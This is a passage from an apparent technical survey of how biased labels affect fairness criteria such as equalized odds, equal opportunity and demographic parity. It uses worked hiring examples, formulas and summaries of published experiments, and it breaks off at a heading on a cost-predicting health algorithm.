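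In the example, v is 0.4 and p is 0.5, so the overlooked applicants make up two sevenths of those marked as unqualified. The recorded FPR is therefore higher than the true FPR by two sevenths of the difference between the true TPR and the true FPR. Consider a model with a true TPR of 80% and a true FPR of 20% in both groups. It satisfies equalized odds against the true outcomes, but its recorded FPR in group B is 37.1%, 17.1 points higher than in group A. Making the model more accurate in both groups makes it look less fair on these labels. The gap grows to 25.7 points if the true TPR rises to 95% and the true FPR falls to 5%, and it is 28.6 points for the correct model.

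The formula also means that the recorded FPR in group B is at least two sevenths of the TPR, even if the model accepts no unqualified person. It can reach zero only if the model accepts nobody qualified in that group. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) analyses random mistakes of the same kind, and equalized odds rules out the correct model there because that model has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% in group A, and no model can match both rates in group B. Equal opportunity still permits the correct model, because the mistakes don't affect the recorded TPR.

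Accuracy measured against the managers' marks also doesn't favour rejecting B's qualified applicants, as long as the mistakes are random and not too common. The managers marked 300 of the 500 correctly and 200 wrongly. A model that accepts all 500 disagrees with 200 marks, and a model that rejects them all disagrees with 300. Since the features cannot separate the 200 from the 300, the correct model is the most accurate one available, even by this measure. Blum and Stangl show that this changes only when wrong marks outnumber right ones among the people the model should accept.

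That point comes sooner if the features predict qualification imperfectly. Suppose the best possible model is wrong about 20% of the people it accepts and 20% of those it rejects. In group B, 80% of the people it would accept are qualified, and 60% of those qualified people have a correct mark. Only 48% of the people it would accept therefore have a positive mark, so rejecting them all gives slightly higher accuracy on the records. Without a fairness requirement, the most accurate model on the records would reject everyone in group B.

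A model that rejects everyone in group B would fail equalized odds. If the best model accepts half of each group, its recorded TPR is 80% in group A, while the model that rejects everyone in group B has a TPR of zero there. The criterion can therefore be a useful check on biased labels when the labeling mistakes are random, although it also penalizes the correct model. It fails completely only when the mistakes are predictable enough for a model to copy.

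### Partly predictable mistakes

Most real mistakes probably lie between these extremes, since a prejudice about career breaks would influence many decisions but not determine all of them. Suppose 250 of B's qualified applicants had taken a career break, and the managers marked 200 of them as unqualified. Suppose also that the managers marked everyone else correctly, and that the features clearly show who is qualified and who has taken a break.

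The model that is most accurate on the records rejects all 250 people with a career break, because the managers marked 200 of them as unqualified and only 50 as qualified. Its recorded accuracy is 97.5%. It accepts 250 of the 300 people in group B marked as qualified, so its recorded TPR there is 83.3% and its equalized odds gap is 16.7 points.

The model's true TPR in group B is 50%, lower than the managers' 60%, because it always makes a mistake that the managers made often. The correct model would still have a recorded accuracy of 90% and a recorded gap of 28.6 points. An auditor using the recorded labels would therefore rate the model that rejects half of B's qualified applicants as both more accurate and fairer.

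### Mistakes in favour of group A

Random mistakes don't undermine equal opportunity in these examples because the mistakes affect only qualified people in the disadvantaged group. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* also considers managers who favour group A by marking some of its unqualified applicants as qualified. This makes the recorded TPR wrong but leaves the recorded FPR correct.

Suppose the managers judge group B correctly but mark 200 of A's 500 unqualified applicants as qualified, at random. Group A now has 700 people marked as qualified, of whom the correct model accepts 500. The model's recorded TPR is therefore 71.4% for A and 100% for B, so it fails equal opportunity by 28.6 points. Group A appears to be disadvantaged even though the managers favoured it. A company choosing between the two criteria therefore needs to know which kind of mistake its managers made.

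Labelling mistakes can also produce a gap in FPR when they are equally common in both groups. Suppose the true base rates are 50% and 30%, and managers overlook a random 20% of qualified applicants in each group. Measured against the managers' labels, a model that classifies every applicant correctly has FPRs of 16.7% and 7.9%. The FPR is higher in the group with the higher base rate because that group has more overlooked applicants and fewer unqualified ones.

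### Models that copy imperfectly

Most models reproduce their labels with some errors. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give a formula for the unfairness that remains when such a model satisfies equalized odds on the records:

true TPR gap = (recorded TPR − recorded FPR) × (difference between the groups in the share of positives with a wrong label).

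The difference in true FPR follows the same pattern, using the share of negatives with a wrong label.

The formula rests on the assumption that the model has no information about people's qualifications beyond what the managers' marks reflect, so among people with the same mark in the same group, it accepts the qualified and the unqualified at the same rate. Suppose its recorded TPR is 80% and its recorded FPR is 20% in both groups. In group B, it then accepts 240 of the 300 qualified people with a correct mark and 40 of the 200 who were overlooked. That is 56% of B's qualified applicants, compared with 80% of A's. The gap of 24 points is 0.6 × 0.4, as the formula predicts.

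For a model that copies the biased labels, the first bracket equals one, so the gap is the full 40 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the true violation grows as a model becomes more accurate on the biased labels.

This conclusion depends on the mistakes being predictable. Wang and colleagues introduce label errors as independent of the features, as in the random case, but the assumption behind their formula does not generally hold in that case. When the mistakes are random, a model can learn what qualified people look like and accept the overlooked ones too. For the correct model, the formula would give a true TPR of 71.4% in group B, but the actual figure is 100%. The result describes models like the copier well, but it is inaccurate for models that do not repeat the managers' mistakes.

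### How much of the recorded difference remains

The equation that McNamara derives for selection rates under equalized odds holds however the mistakes arose. The proof takes two steps. In a group with recorded base rate π, the model selects positives at the rate TPR and negatives at the rate FPR, so that

selection rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR = FPR + π × (TPR − FPR).

Equalized odds makes TPR and FPR the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's therefore cancels the first FPR and leaves

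difference in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × (π_A − π_B).

The next table applies this to the recorded base rates of 50% and 30%. Its last two columns show how many qualified applicants the model accepts if, as Wang and colleagues assume, it has no information beyond what the marks reflect.

| Recorded TPR and FPR | Selected, A | Selected, B | Difference | Qualified accepted, A | Qualified accepted, B |
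|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 50% | 38% | 12 points | 80% | 56% |
| 95% and 5% | 50% | 32% | 18 points | 95% | 59% |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 100% | 60% |

As the model improves, the difference in selection rates rises from 12 points to 20, which is the full recorded difference. Since the two groups are equally qualified, all of it comes from the managers' mistakes.

Yeom and Tschantz use the term "disparity amplification" for a difference in selection rates that exceeds the true difference between groups. They prove that a model satisfying equalized odds never amplifies disparity when the labels are right but can when they are wrong. By McNamara's equation, if only some share of the recorded difference is real, a model that satisfies equalized odds and predicts better than chance amplifies the disparity exactly when TPR minus FPR is larger than that share. If half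 of the recorded 20-point difference were real, the true difference would be 10 points, and even the weakest model in the table, whose selection rates differ by 12 points, would amplify the disparity.

Yeom and Tschantz propose a test that limits the difference in selection rates to the recorded difference multiplied by the share of it that is real. If none of the difference is real, the test becomes demographic parity. An auditor has to estimate the share from evidence outside the records. If the estimate is too high, the test permits amplification, and if it is too low, the test forces the model to make errors, as demographic parity does when base rates really differ.

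### The case for the criterion

McNamara's theorem also supports a reply to critics of equalized odds. Models rarely predict human behaviour perfectly, so in practice the criterion nearly always narrows the recorded disparity. In the first row of the table, it removes 8 of the 20 points. Without a fairness requirement, a model may reproduce the whole disparity, as McNamara's model of reoffending in Broward County did.

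McNamara followed that model with a small experiment. Before training, he altered the records to make race harder to infer, strengthening the alteration in stages. The average predictions for African Americans and others moved closer together, both overall and separately among recorded reoffenders and people with no recorded reoffence. The model also became somewhat worse at ranking people by risk. McNamara presents this as anecdotal support for a link that the theorem then establishes. He calls the narrowing that equalized odds requires a form of "algorithmic affirmative action".

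The reply is correct about selection rates, and it counts against the claim that equalized odds merely reproduces the disparities in the labels, which is strictly true only of a perfect copier. But the gap in selection rates narrows because of the model's errors, and this does little for the people whom the managers overlooked. In the example, the copier accepts 300 people from group B, all of them qualified. The model in the first row accepts 380, of whom 280 are qualified. Group B gains 80 places, but 20 fewer of its qualified members are accepted. The gap in acceptance rates between the two groups' qualified applicants falls from 40 points to 24 only because the model also rejects 100 qualified people in group A.

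The amount of narrowing depends on the model's error rates, not on the amount of label bias. The same TPR and FPR narrow the difference by the same 8 points whether all of the recorded difference is false or none of it is.

### When the criterion holds only approximately

Audits normally allow some tolerance, and McNamara extends the theorem to cover it. In his version, each group's TPR and FPR may differ from the overall rates by a fraction δ of those rates. The difference in selection rates must then lie within δβ of the value that the exact theorem gives, where

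β = s × TPR + (2 − s) × FPR

and s is the sum of the two recorded base rates.

For base rates of 50% and 30%, s is 0.8. With an overall TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, β is 0.88. A tolerance of 5% lets each group's TPR differ from the overall rate by up to 4 points and its FPR by up to 1 point. The difference in selection rates can then be anywhere from 7.6 to 16.4 points, instead of exactly 12. At a tolerance of about 9%, the bound no longer guarantees that the model narrows the recorded difference, and at about 14%, it no longer rules out equal selection rates.

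The equalized odds gap is the larger of the differences in TPR and FPR between the groups. If it is at most g points, the difference in selection rates is within g points of the value the theorem gives for either group's TPR and FPR. A 5-point tolerance can therefore raise or lower the disparity by at most 5 points. For a highly accurate model, an increase of that size could make the difference in selection rates larger than the difference in the labels.

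### Why demographic parity conflicts with the criterion

The conflict between equalized odds and demographic parity also follows from McNamara's equation. Selection rates can be equal only if the recorded base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR.

Bargh and colleagues illustrate the choice with their mortgage example, in which 33% of established workers and 10% of young workers repay on time. One classifier has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds, but it selects 43% of established workers and 34% of young workers. Another classifier also has a TPR of 70% in both groups and selects 30% of each, so it satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity. Its FPR, the share it selects of applicants who would not repay, is 10% for established workers and 26% for young workers.

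Bargh and colleagues recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on demographic parity. They assume the labels are free of discrimination, which they consider realistic for repayment but possibly unrealistic for past hiring decisions. The same algebra applies to biased labels. In the hiring example, the correct model satisfies equalized odds against the true outcomes, and it also satisfies demographic parity because the groups are equally qualified. The two criteria conflict only when the company measures equalized odds against the managers' marks. A conflict can therefore indicate either a real difference between the groups or a difference in how managers judged them.

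### What happens when base rates change

Equalized odds has an advantage over demographic parity when the frequency of the outcome changes after training. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, give the example of a hospital that trained a model on data from 2019 and adjusted it to satisfy equalized odds. By 2023, the disease had become more common in one demographic group but not in another. They prove that the model still satisfies the criterion if, within each group, the features of people with a given label have the same distribution as before.

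A model's decision depends on a person's features and group. If a group's base rate changes but the features of its ill people do not, the model still flags the same share of them. The same holds for healthy people, so the TPR and FPR do not change. The selection rate changes because it is an average of these two rates weighted by the base rate. For a group with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, a rise in the base rate from 30% to 50% raises the selection rate from 38% to 50%.

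Demographic parity is therefore much less stable. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model that satisfies it at one pair of base rates will generally fail it at another, unless the two rates change in a particular proportion. When they varied the base rates on synthetic data, the demographic parity gap rose from almost zero to more than 20 points, while the equalized odds gap stayed at about 3. They also developed a method that restores demographic parity without new labels. In one test, it cut the demographic parity gap from 10.6 points to 2.0, but it also lowered accuracy by about two points and raised the equalized odds gap from 2.9 points to about 15.

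These experiments confirm the mathematics but do not show how often the assumption holds in practice. Asiaee and Aryan created the changes themselves, in ways that kept the features stable within each combination of label and group. The features might not stay stable at a hospital that began to diagnose milder cases, because the people labelled ill would then have different symptoms.

Label bias can violate the assumption in the same way. Suppose the managers judged both groups correctly in one year, then began overlooking qualified people in group B at random. B's recorded base rate falls from 50% to 30%, as it could if the outcome had become less common, but the people marked as unqualified now include 200 with the features of qualified applicants. The correct model's recorded gap rises from zero to 28.6 points, although neither the model nor the applicants have changed.

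If the company loses the files of 200 qualified Group B applicants at random instead of marking those applicants as unqualified, the correct model keeps its gap of zero. Group B then has 300 qualified and 500 unqualified people on record, a base rate of 37.5%, but each category still has the same mix of features. Blum and Stangl find more generally that the correct model satisfies equalized odds when the training data omit some of a group's positives at random, but not when the data mislabel them.

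## Training a model under equalized odds on biased labels

A company can impose equalized odds during training, as well as use it in an audit afterwards. Training under this constraint means looking for the most accurate model among those whose error rates match across groups, with both accuracy and error rates measured against the recorded labels.

If the managers' mistakes follow a pattern in the application files, equalized odds may have no effect on training. The copier in the hiring example has perfect recorded accuracy and no recorded gap, so training under equalized odds returns it unchanged and B's 200 overlooked applicants stay rejected. If the mistakes are random, equalized odds can help or harm, depending on the kind of error in the data.

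### Can a fairness requirement recover the best classifier?

A fairness requirement normally lowers accuracy because it excludes some models. But biased labels can lead training to the wrong model, and a requirement that excludes that model may improve accuracy on the true outcomes. Blum and Stangl set a strict test, which a requirement passes only if training under it on the biased data returns the Bayes optimal classifier for the unbiased data, the most accurate one possible.

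By assumption, this best classifier accepts the same share of groups A and B. Each person's true outcome differs from the classifier's decision with probability η, which is below one half and the same for everyone. The two groups therefore have equal true base rates, and the best classifier is equally accurate for both.

Bias then distorts the data on group B. Some of its qualified members may be missing at random, which Blum and Stangl call under-representation bias. Each qualified member who remains may also receive a negative label with probability v, which they call labeling bias. In the most general version, some of B's unqualified members may be missing too. Training may use group membership and unlimited data.

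Training under a fairness criterion can fail to select the best classifier in two ways. The best classifier may violate the criterion on the biased data, so training excludes it. Or it may satisfy the criterion, but training selects a worse model that appears more accurate on the biased data.

### Why equal opportunity succeeds

Random labelling mistakes leave B's recorded TPR equal to its true TPR, so the best classifier still satisfies equal opportunity. Whether it also appears more accurate than other classifiers on the recorded labels depends on the label counts.

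Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants. The best classifier accepts 500 from each group, and 20% of its acceptances and 20% of its rejections are wrong. The managers judged group A correctly but marked a random 40% of B's qualified applicants as unqualified. The table shows how the managers marked the applicants the best classifier accepts.

| Accepted by the best classifier | Marked as qualified | Marked as unqualified |
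|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 |
| Group B | 240 | 260 |
| Both groups | 640 | 360 |

Without a fairness requirement, training produces a model that rejects all of group B, because this lowers the number of disagreements with the managers from 260 to 240. Under equal opportunity, a model with a TPR of zero in B must also have a TPR of zero in A. It would have to reject everyone, which raises the total number of disagreements from 360 to 640. Training therefore favours the best classifier, which has 280 fewer disagreements than a model that rejects everyone.

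Blum and Stangl prove that this count decides the matter in general. Training under equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if positive labels outnumber negative ones among everyone it accepts, and negative labels outnumber positive ones among everyone it rejects, with both groups counted together. When no records are missing, the requirement on rejected people always holds. The requirement on accepted people becomes

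(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2v) − η] > 0,

where r is B's share of the population. The first term is the surplus of positive labels in group A. The second is the surplus in group B, which can be negative.

With two groups of equal size and 20% error, the condition holds as long as the managers overlook fewer than 75% of B's qualified applicants. The condition is easier to meet when B is small. If B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the error is below one third, equal opportunity recovers the best classifier for any v below 100%, however many of B's records are missing at random.

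The proof starts from any other pair of classifiers, one per group, that satisfies equal opportunity. Blum and Stangl adjust the pair, without changing its TPR or increasing its recorded error, until each classifier differs from the best one only by accepting too many people or only by accepting too few. The recorded error of the adjusted pair is a weighted average of the best classifier's error and that of a model that accepts everyone or rejects everyone. The best classifier therefore has a lower recorded error than the original pair if it has a lower recorded error than both the model that accepts everyone and the model that rejects everyone.

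### Missing people and mislabelled people

Equalized odds also recovers the best classifier if B's qualified members are merely missing, since random deletion leaves its TPRs and FPRs equal.

Suppose the managers made no mistakes but the company lost the files of 80% of B's qualified applicants. Among the people in B whom the best classifier accepts, 80 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants remain, so training without a fairness requirement would reject the whole group. Under equalized odds, the model would have to reject group A as well. Across both groups, the best classifier accepts 480 qualified and 200 unqualified applicants, so training would choose it over rejecting everyone.

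When the managers instead mislabel B's qualified applicants as unqualified, equalized odds excludes the best classifier, because the mislabeled applicants it accepts are counted as false positives and raise its recorded false positive rate in B. More data would not help, because the labels cause the violation.

A simpler case shows which model training produces instead. Suppose the features identify exactly who is qualified, 500 people in each group are qualified, and the managers overlooked a random 200 of those in B. Without a fairness requirement, training produces the correct model. Under equalized odds, a model that accepts all of B's qualified applicants has a recorded FPR of at least 28.6% in B, and A's FPR must match it. The most accurate permitted model accepts everyone qualified in both groups and a random 143 of A's unqualified applicants. An audit against the managers' marks would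 find no gap between the groups. The true FPR would be 28.6% in A and zero in B, so the requirement gives extra places to the group that the managers already favoured.

Equal opportunity's guarantee no longer holds when the labeling mistakes depend on the features. In the career-break example, training without a fairness requirement rejects 250 of B's qualified applicants, 200 of whom the managers marked as unqualified, and B's recorded TPR is 83.3%. A model can equalize the recorded TPRs by accepting these 250 people, which results in 200 disagreements with the managers. It can also equalize them by still rejecting the 250 and rejecting 83 of A's qualified applicants as well, which results in 133 disagreements. Training under equal opportunity produces the second model, which rejects more people, because it disagrees with the managers less often.

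If group A were twice as large, matching B's lower TPR would mean rejecting 167 of A's qualified applicants, and accepting the 250 would produce fewer recorded errors. Under equalized odds, accepting the 250 never produces fewer recorded errors, however large group A is, because it raises B's recorded FPR and so forces the model to accept unqualified people in A.

### Extending the result

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, take a different route to the same theorem. They start from q, the probability that a person with given features and group membership is qualified. The most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity accepts people whose q exceeds a cut-off, which can differ between groups. In group B, the biased data changes this probability to

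(1 − v)q / [(1 − c)q + c],

where c is the share of B's unqualified people who remain in the data divided by the share of its qualified people who remain. If no records are missing, c is 1 and the expression reduces to (1 − v)q.

This change keeps the members of each group in the same order by q, so bias can only move the cut-off. In the original model, everyone's q is either 1 − η or η, for example 80% or 20%. The cut-off can therefore move between these two values without changing the decision about anyone.

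Sharma and Deshpande prove that recovery still works if the error probability varies from person to person but never exceeds a limit below one half, a condition called Massart noise. The inequalities are the same as before, with this limit in place of η. When the error probability is constant, they show that the inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient.

For arbitrary data, some people may lie very close to the cut-off, so the guarantee requires letting the classifier decline to decide a small fraction of cases, at a penalty. Another version applies to any chosen class of models, provided that the best model in the class is both fair and robust. Neither extension solves the problem that labelling bias causes for equalized odds, because the mislabelled people still raise the best classifier's recorded FPR in group B.

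### Does the criterion still hold on correct data?

A firm may only want the criterion it imposed on biased data to hold for the people it actually assesses, which is a more modest aim than finding the best classifier. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* studies whether it does for a firm that scores each applicant and sets a cut-off for each group. The firm gains from accepting qualified people and loses from accepting unqualified ones. The two groups may have different true base rates.

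Proposition 1 in the paper covers the case where earlier decision-makers overlooked some of B's qualified members at random. If the firm imposes demographic parity or equal TPR on these records, the criterion also holds on correct data, but equal FPR does not.

Requiring equal false positive rates fails because those rates depend on the scores of people labelled unqualified, and these labelling mistakes distort only that group's distribution of scores. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, so it is vulnerable to the same mistakes. Demographic parity uses the scores of all applicants, which wrong labels do not change.

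Labelling bias still causes harm when the fairness criterion continues to hold. Under demographic parity or equal TPR, the cut-offs for both groups rise as the bias grows, and the firm earns less. Wrong labels in group B would raise only B's cut-off without a fairness requirement, but a requirement links the two cut-offs, so members of A also find it harder to be accepted. According to the paper, this gives the firm a stronger reason to correct B's data.

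In Blum and Stangl's model, the cut-offs can move like this and still allow exact recovery, because nobody's probability of being qualified lies near the cut-off. When scores vary continuously, as they do here, any movement changes the decision for someone.

Blum and Stangl also judge demographic parity more harshly. They require the best classifier, whereas a firm can satisfy demographic parity with cut-offs that are too high. Their counterexample also relies on people missing from the data. If half of each group is qualified and half of B's qualified members are missing, a perfect classifier accepts half of A but only a third of B in the remaining data, which violates demographic parity.

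They also apply this conclusion to labelling bias, where it is too negative. Wrong labels do not remove anyone from the data, so the best classifier still accepts equal shares of both groups. In the example with 640 positive and 360 negative labels, a model that rejected all of B would also have to reject all of A under demographic parity, as it would under equal opportunity. Sharma and Deshpande later gave necessary and sufficient conditions for recovery under demographic parity. When no records are missing, the condition that prevents training from rejecting everyone reduces to the inequality for equal opportunity.

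### How the ranking depends on the bias

The next table adds two cases from *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* to these results and shows whether a criterion imposed on the biased data generally still holds on correct data.

| Bias in the training data | Demographic parity | Equal TPR | Equal FPR | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's qualified people missing at random | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
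| B's qualified people labelled unqualified at random | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A's unqualified people labelled qualified at random | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Scores of B's qualified people too low | No | No | Yes | No |

Demographic parity is the only criterion that is robust to labelling mistakes against group B and in favour of group A. It fails when people are missing from the data or scores are wrong. If the scores of B's unqualified people are also too low, equal false positive rates fail too. A company therefore needs to know what kind of bias its data has before it can choose a robust criterion.

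The paper tested these predictions on three data sets. The first was the FICO credit data that Hardt and colleagues had used, restricted to Black and white borrowers. The experiment treated the recorded repayment probabilities as correct and lowered those of Black borrowers by up to half. Under equal FPR, the FPR gap on the correct data rose from below 1 percentage point to about 4. The gaps under demographic parity and equal TPR stayed small, as predicted. Equalized odds also performed fairly well, but the paper attributes this to the particular data and reports that the result did not hold in general.

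Without a fairness requirement, the profit-maximizing lender excluded all Black borrowers even at fairly low levels of bias. Every criterion, including equal FPR, prevented this. When the bias was severe, a lender under equal FPR could earn more than one with no requirement.

The other data sets were Adult, used to predict high income, and German Credit, used to predict credit risk. The experiment flipped up to half of the positive labels of women in Adult and of people under 30 in German Credit. It then trained logistic regression models under each criterion and averaged 10 runs for Adult and 30 for German Credit. Demographic parity and equal TPR again held on test data with correct labels, while equal FPR and equalized odds did not. Some of the constrained models were more accurate on the test data than the unconstrained model.

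When the experiment instead labelled unqualified members of the advantaged group as qualified, equal TPR did not hold on Adult, as the theory predicts. It did hold on German Credit, where few labels could be flipped. Unqualified people over 30 made up only 15.2% of that data, while qualified people over 30 made up 43.7%. The TPRs there also had little room to rise because they started at 92.3% and 84.5%.

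### How much data recovery needs

The recovery theorems assume unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested how equalized odds performs with finite samples. They generated artificial data in which group B was 20% of the population and the best classifier had an error rate of 40%. They then damaged the training data and trained logistic regression models on it under equalized odds. They mainly measured how often the trained model agreed with the best classifier on undamaged test cases, averaged over 50 runs.

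The first experiments tested missing positives in group B, where, in theory, recovery is expected. Across all levels of bias, average agreement was 83.7% with 300 training examples, 94.2% with 3,000 and 98.2% with 30,000. With 300 examples and 90% of B's positives missing, agreement within group B was only about 64%. The model had only seven parameters, so larger models would probably need more data.

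With 3,000 examples, a model trained without the criterion agreed with the best classifier more often than one trained with it when no more than 20% of B's positives were missing. According to the theory, at 40% error, positive labels outnumber negative ones among the people in B the best classifier accepts until a third of B's positives are missing. Below that level, unconstrained training would find the best classifier with enough data, so the criterion corrects nothing and only adds a source of sampling error.

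Akpinar and colleagues next added different amounts of label noise to the groups, randomly flipping 40% of A's labels and between 0% and 45% of B's. Agreement in group B fell as its noise level moved away from 40%, even though this usually meant B's labels were cleaner than A's. Measured against the noisy labels, the best classifier has a TPR of 60% in A, but its TPR in B changes with B's noise level. Equalized odds therefore excludes it unless the noise levels match.

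The same decline occurred when they varied the noise only among B's positives and kept it at 40% everywhere else. In both tests the noise also turned negative labels into positive ones, whereas Blum and Stangl's managers only overlook qualified people. Equal opportunity, the weaker criterion, would also have ruled out the best classifier here, so the experiment does not show that it has an advantage over equalized odds.

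Unequal base rates caused the largest failure. In one test, the best classifier accepted 80% of group A and 50% of group B, and 40% of B's positives were missing from the training data. The trained model agreed with the best classifier on only 42.3% of group B, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Injected bias in real data

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* measures the damage that biased data does when training includes no fairness requirement. The experiments used seven data sets, two of them medical images, and divided one data set into groups in two ways, making eight comparisons. They flipped 0% to 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels or removed 0% to 100% of that group from the training data, but added no bias to the test data. The table gives the TPR gap, the measure used for equal opportunity, for six of the eight comparisons. The gaps are in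 percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Data and groups | No injected bias | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Group removed from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by gender | 8 | 21 | 55 | 21 |
| Chest X-rays, by gender | 1 | 9 | 48 | 6 |
| Community crime, by race | 33 | 39 | 67 | 28 |
| German Credit, by age | 7 | 10 | 25 | 6 |
| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
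| COMPAS, by race | 17 | 21 | 15 | 16 |

Flipped labels usually did more harm than people missing from the data. In Blum and Stangl's model, flipping 20% of group B's positive labels would do no harm if the best classifier's error was below 37.5%, because most of the people it accepts would still have positive labels. On the Adult dataset, however, the same share of flips raised the gap from 8 points to 21, probably because many real people are close to the cut-off, so a small shift changes the decisions about them.

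The damage also depended on how well the other features revealed group membership. In the chest X-rays and Adult, a model could identify the group almost perfectly or very well, and the flips mainly lowered the disadvantaged group's TPR. In the employment and COMPAS data, race was much harder to infer, and the flips lowered both groups' TPR, which kept the gap small. A small gap on such data can therefore hide errors in both groups.

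In six of the eight comparisons with 20% of positives flipped, the average TPR gap was smaller when the disadvantaged group was removed from training than when it was included. The largest reduction was 13 points, in the gap between married and unmarried people in Adult. Several of the other reductions were small compared with the variation between runs. Still, the result suggests that collecting more data on a group may not help if the new labels contain the same bias.

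### An equalized odds penalty on faulty outlines

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* tests equalized odds as a remedy during training. In one experiment on 30,000 images of faces, the researchers shrank the outlines for some of the women's faces and left the men's unchanged. They then penalized the model for differences between the groups in pixel-level TPR and FPR, computed from the faulty outlines. They evaluated the model by comparing how well its outlines overlapped with clean ones for men and for women.

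When half of the women's outlines were faulty, the gap in overlap was 5.5 points without a penalty, 5.7 with an equalized odds penalty and 5.6 with a demographic parity penalty. On microscope images of cells, the equalized odds penalty reduced the gap from 4.4 points to 3.6. On images of skin lesions, it reduced the gap from 19.6 points to 13.9, but average overlap also fell, from 81.7% to 79.8%. The lesion result is less certain because those images have several competing outlines and no single correct one.

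A method designed for label bias did much better on the faces. It learns how the outlines of the two groups differ, then produces every outline in the style of the group with more reliable labels. This reduced the gap from 5.5 points to 0.5 and raised average overlap from 93.1% to 96.8%. When all of the women's outlines were faulty, it reduced the gap from 21.0 points to 8.9. The method needs someone to identify the group with more reliable labels. An automatic version instead uses the group that the model learned more easily, and it left gaps of 4.2 points in the first case and 16.1 in the second.

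### Correcting the labels by reweighting

A company can also try to undo the bias before or during training by giving some records more weight. In Blum and Stangl's version, the company increases the weight of B's positive labels until positive labels make up the same share of B's data as of A's.

Suppose half of A's applicants have positive labels but only 300 of B's 1,000 do. Each positive label in B then counts as 2.33, so that the 300 positive labels weigh as much as the 700 negative ones. Among the B applicants the best classifier accepts, the 240 positive labels count as 560 and outweigh the 260 negative ones. Among those it rejects, the 60 positive labels count as 140, less than the 440 negative ones. With these weights, training therefore finds the best classifier without needing a fairness requirement.

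Reweighting works when people are either missing or mislabelled, but it can fail when both happen. Suppose group B has 200 qualified and 600 unqualified members, so its base rate is 25%, the same as A's. The managers label 100 of the qualified members as unqualified, and 400 of the unqualified members are missing from the records. Of the 400 people left in B's records, 100 have positive labels, which is still 25%. Reweighting therefore changes nothing, although half of B's qualified members have the wrong label. Equal opportunity still recovers the best classifier in this case if group A is large enough.

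Jiang and Nachum (2019) offer a more general method in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*. They assume that the true labels satisfy the company's chosen fairness criterion, and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. The second assumption might hold if the managers tried to be accurate but were prejudiced.

Under demographic parity, these assumptions imply that bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by a constant in each group. For example, bias that lowers a borderline applicant's chance of a positive label from 50% to 30% would lower a strong applicant's chance only from 90% to 79%. If the managers instead overlooked a random 40% of qualified people, the strong applicant's chance would fall to 54%. Jiang and Nachum's model therefore describes managers who make most of their mistakes on borderline cases.

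The method trains a model and checks whether it satisfies equalized odds. If the model selects too few people from a group, the method gives that group's positive labels more weight and its negative labels less, then trains again. Jiang and Nachum prove that training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, but with a somewhat different mix of applicants.

Equalized odds fits this method less well because checking it requires the true labels. Jiang and Nachum approximate the missing information with separate weights for each combination of group and recorded label. But assuming that the true labels satisfy equalized odds does little to constrain them, since any set of yes-or-no labels satisfies the criterion when compared with itself. In practice, a company has to check the criterion against the recorded labels, so if the model copied those labels, the method would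 not change the weights.

Their benchmark results show that the method can reduce recorded violations of equalized odds. On Adult, it cut the violation from 12.0 points to 2.2, and the error rate rose from 14.2% to 14.6%. On the community crime data, the violation fell from 55.1 points to 7.7, but the error rate rose from 11.6% to 26.7%. These figures cannot show whether the method corrected any labels, because the test labels may contain the same bias.

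In another experiment, which did have correct test labels, Jiang and Nachum changed a random 20% of the training labels for images of handwritten digits to "2". They then required the model to predict "2" for 10% of images, the true rate. Accuracy on the correct labels was 88.2% without any correction, 94.1% with a standard form of constrained training and 96.2% with reweighting. Training on the true labels gave 97.9%. The requirement worked because it added a fact missing from the faulty labels, which equalized odds measured on those labels does not do.

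### Checking the assumptions behind a correction

Every correction depends on some belief about the unbiased world. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) make this belief explicit and derive what the biased data should look like if it is true. They consider a world where positive labels are equally common in both groups, and one where people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group. Base rates can differ in the second world if the groups have different features.

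They combine each possibility with label bias or selection bias. Under label bias, as they define it, the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's true label and group, so the recorded chance of a positive label is a linear function of the true chance within each group. Under selection bias, the chance that a person appears in the data also depends only on true label and group, and the odds of a positive label change by a constant factor. Jiang and Nachum's assumptions produce this same relationship under demographic parity, so their method treats biased judgements mathematically as if people were missing from the data.

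Reducing a measured disparity does not necessarily recover the unbiased world. Favier and colleagues point out that a correction has to change the labels of the right people, and that changing other labels can take the data even further from the truth. They also show that minimizing a fairness measure does not always produce the fairest possible distribution.

An analyst can use their equations to test a proposed correction. Suppose a company believes that applicants with the same features are equally likely to be qualified in both groups, and that its managers overlooked a random 40% of qualified people in group B. For every combination of features, the share of positive labels in B should be 60% of the share in A. If B's share is instead 90% of A's for people with continuous careers and 30% of A's for people with career breaks, at least one of the company's beliefs is wrong, and applying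 a single weight to all of B's positive labels will not correct the data.

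## Proxy labels: medical cost, arrest and other substitutes

Researchers who have a second, more accurate label for the same people can measure label bias instead of assuming it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had such a label in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, which studied a commercial algorithm that predicts which patients will need the most care. The algorithm's label was medical cost, but the hospital's records also showed how ill each patient was.

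### A health algorithm that predicted cost

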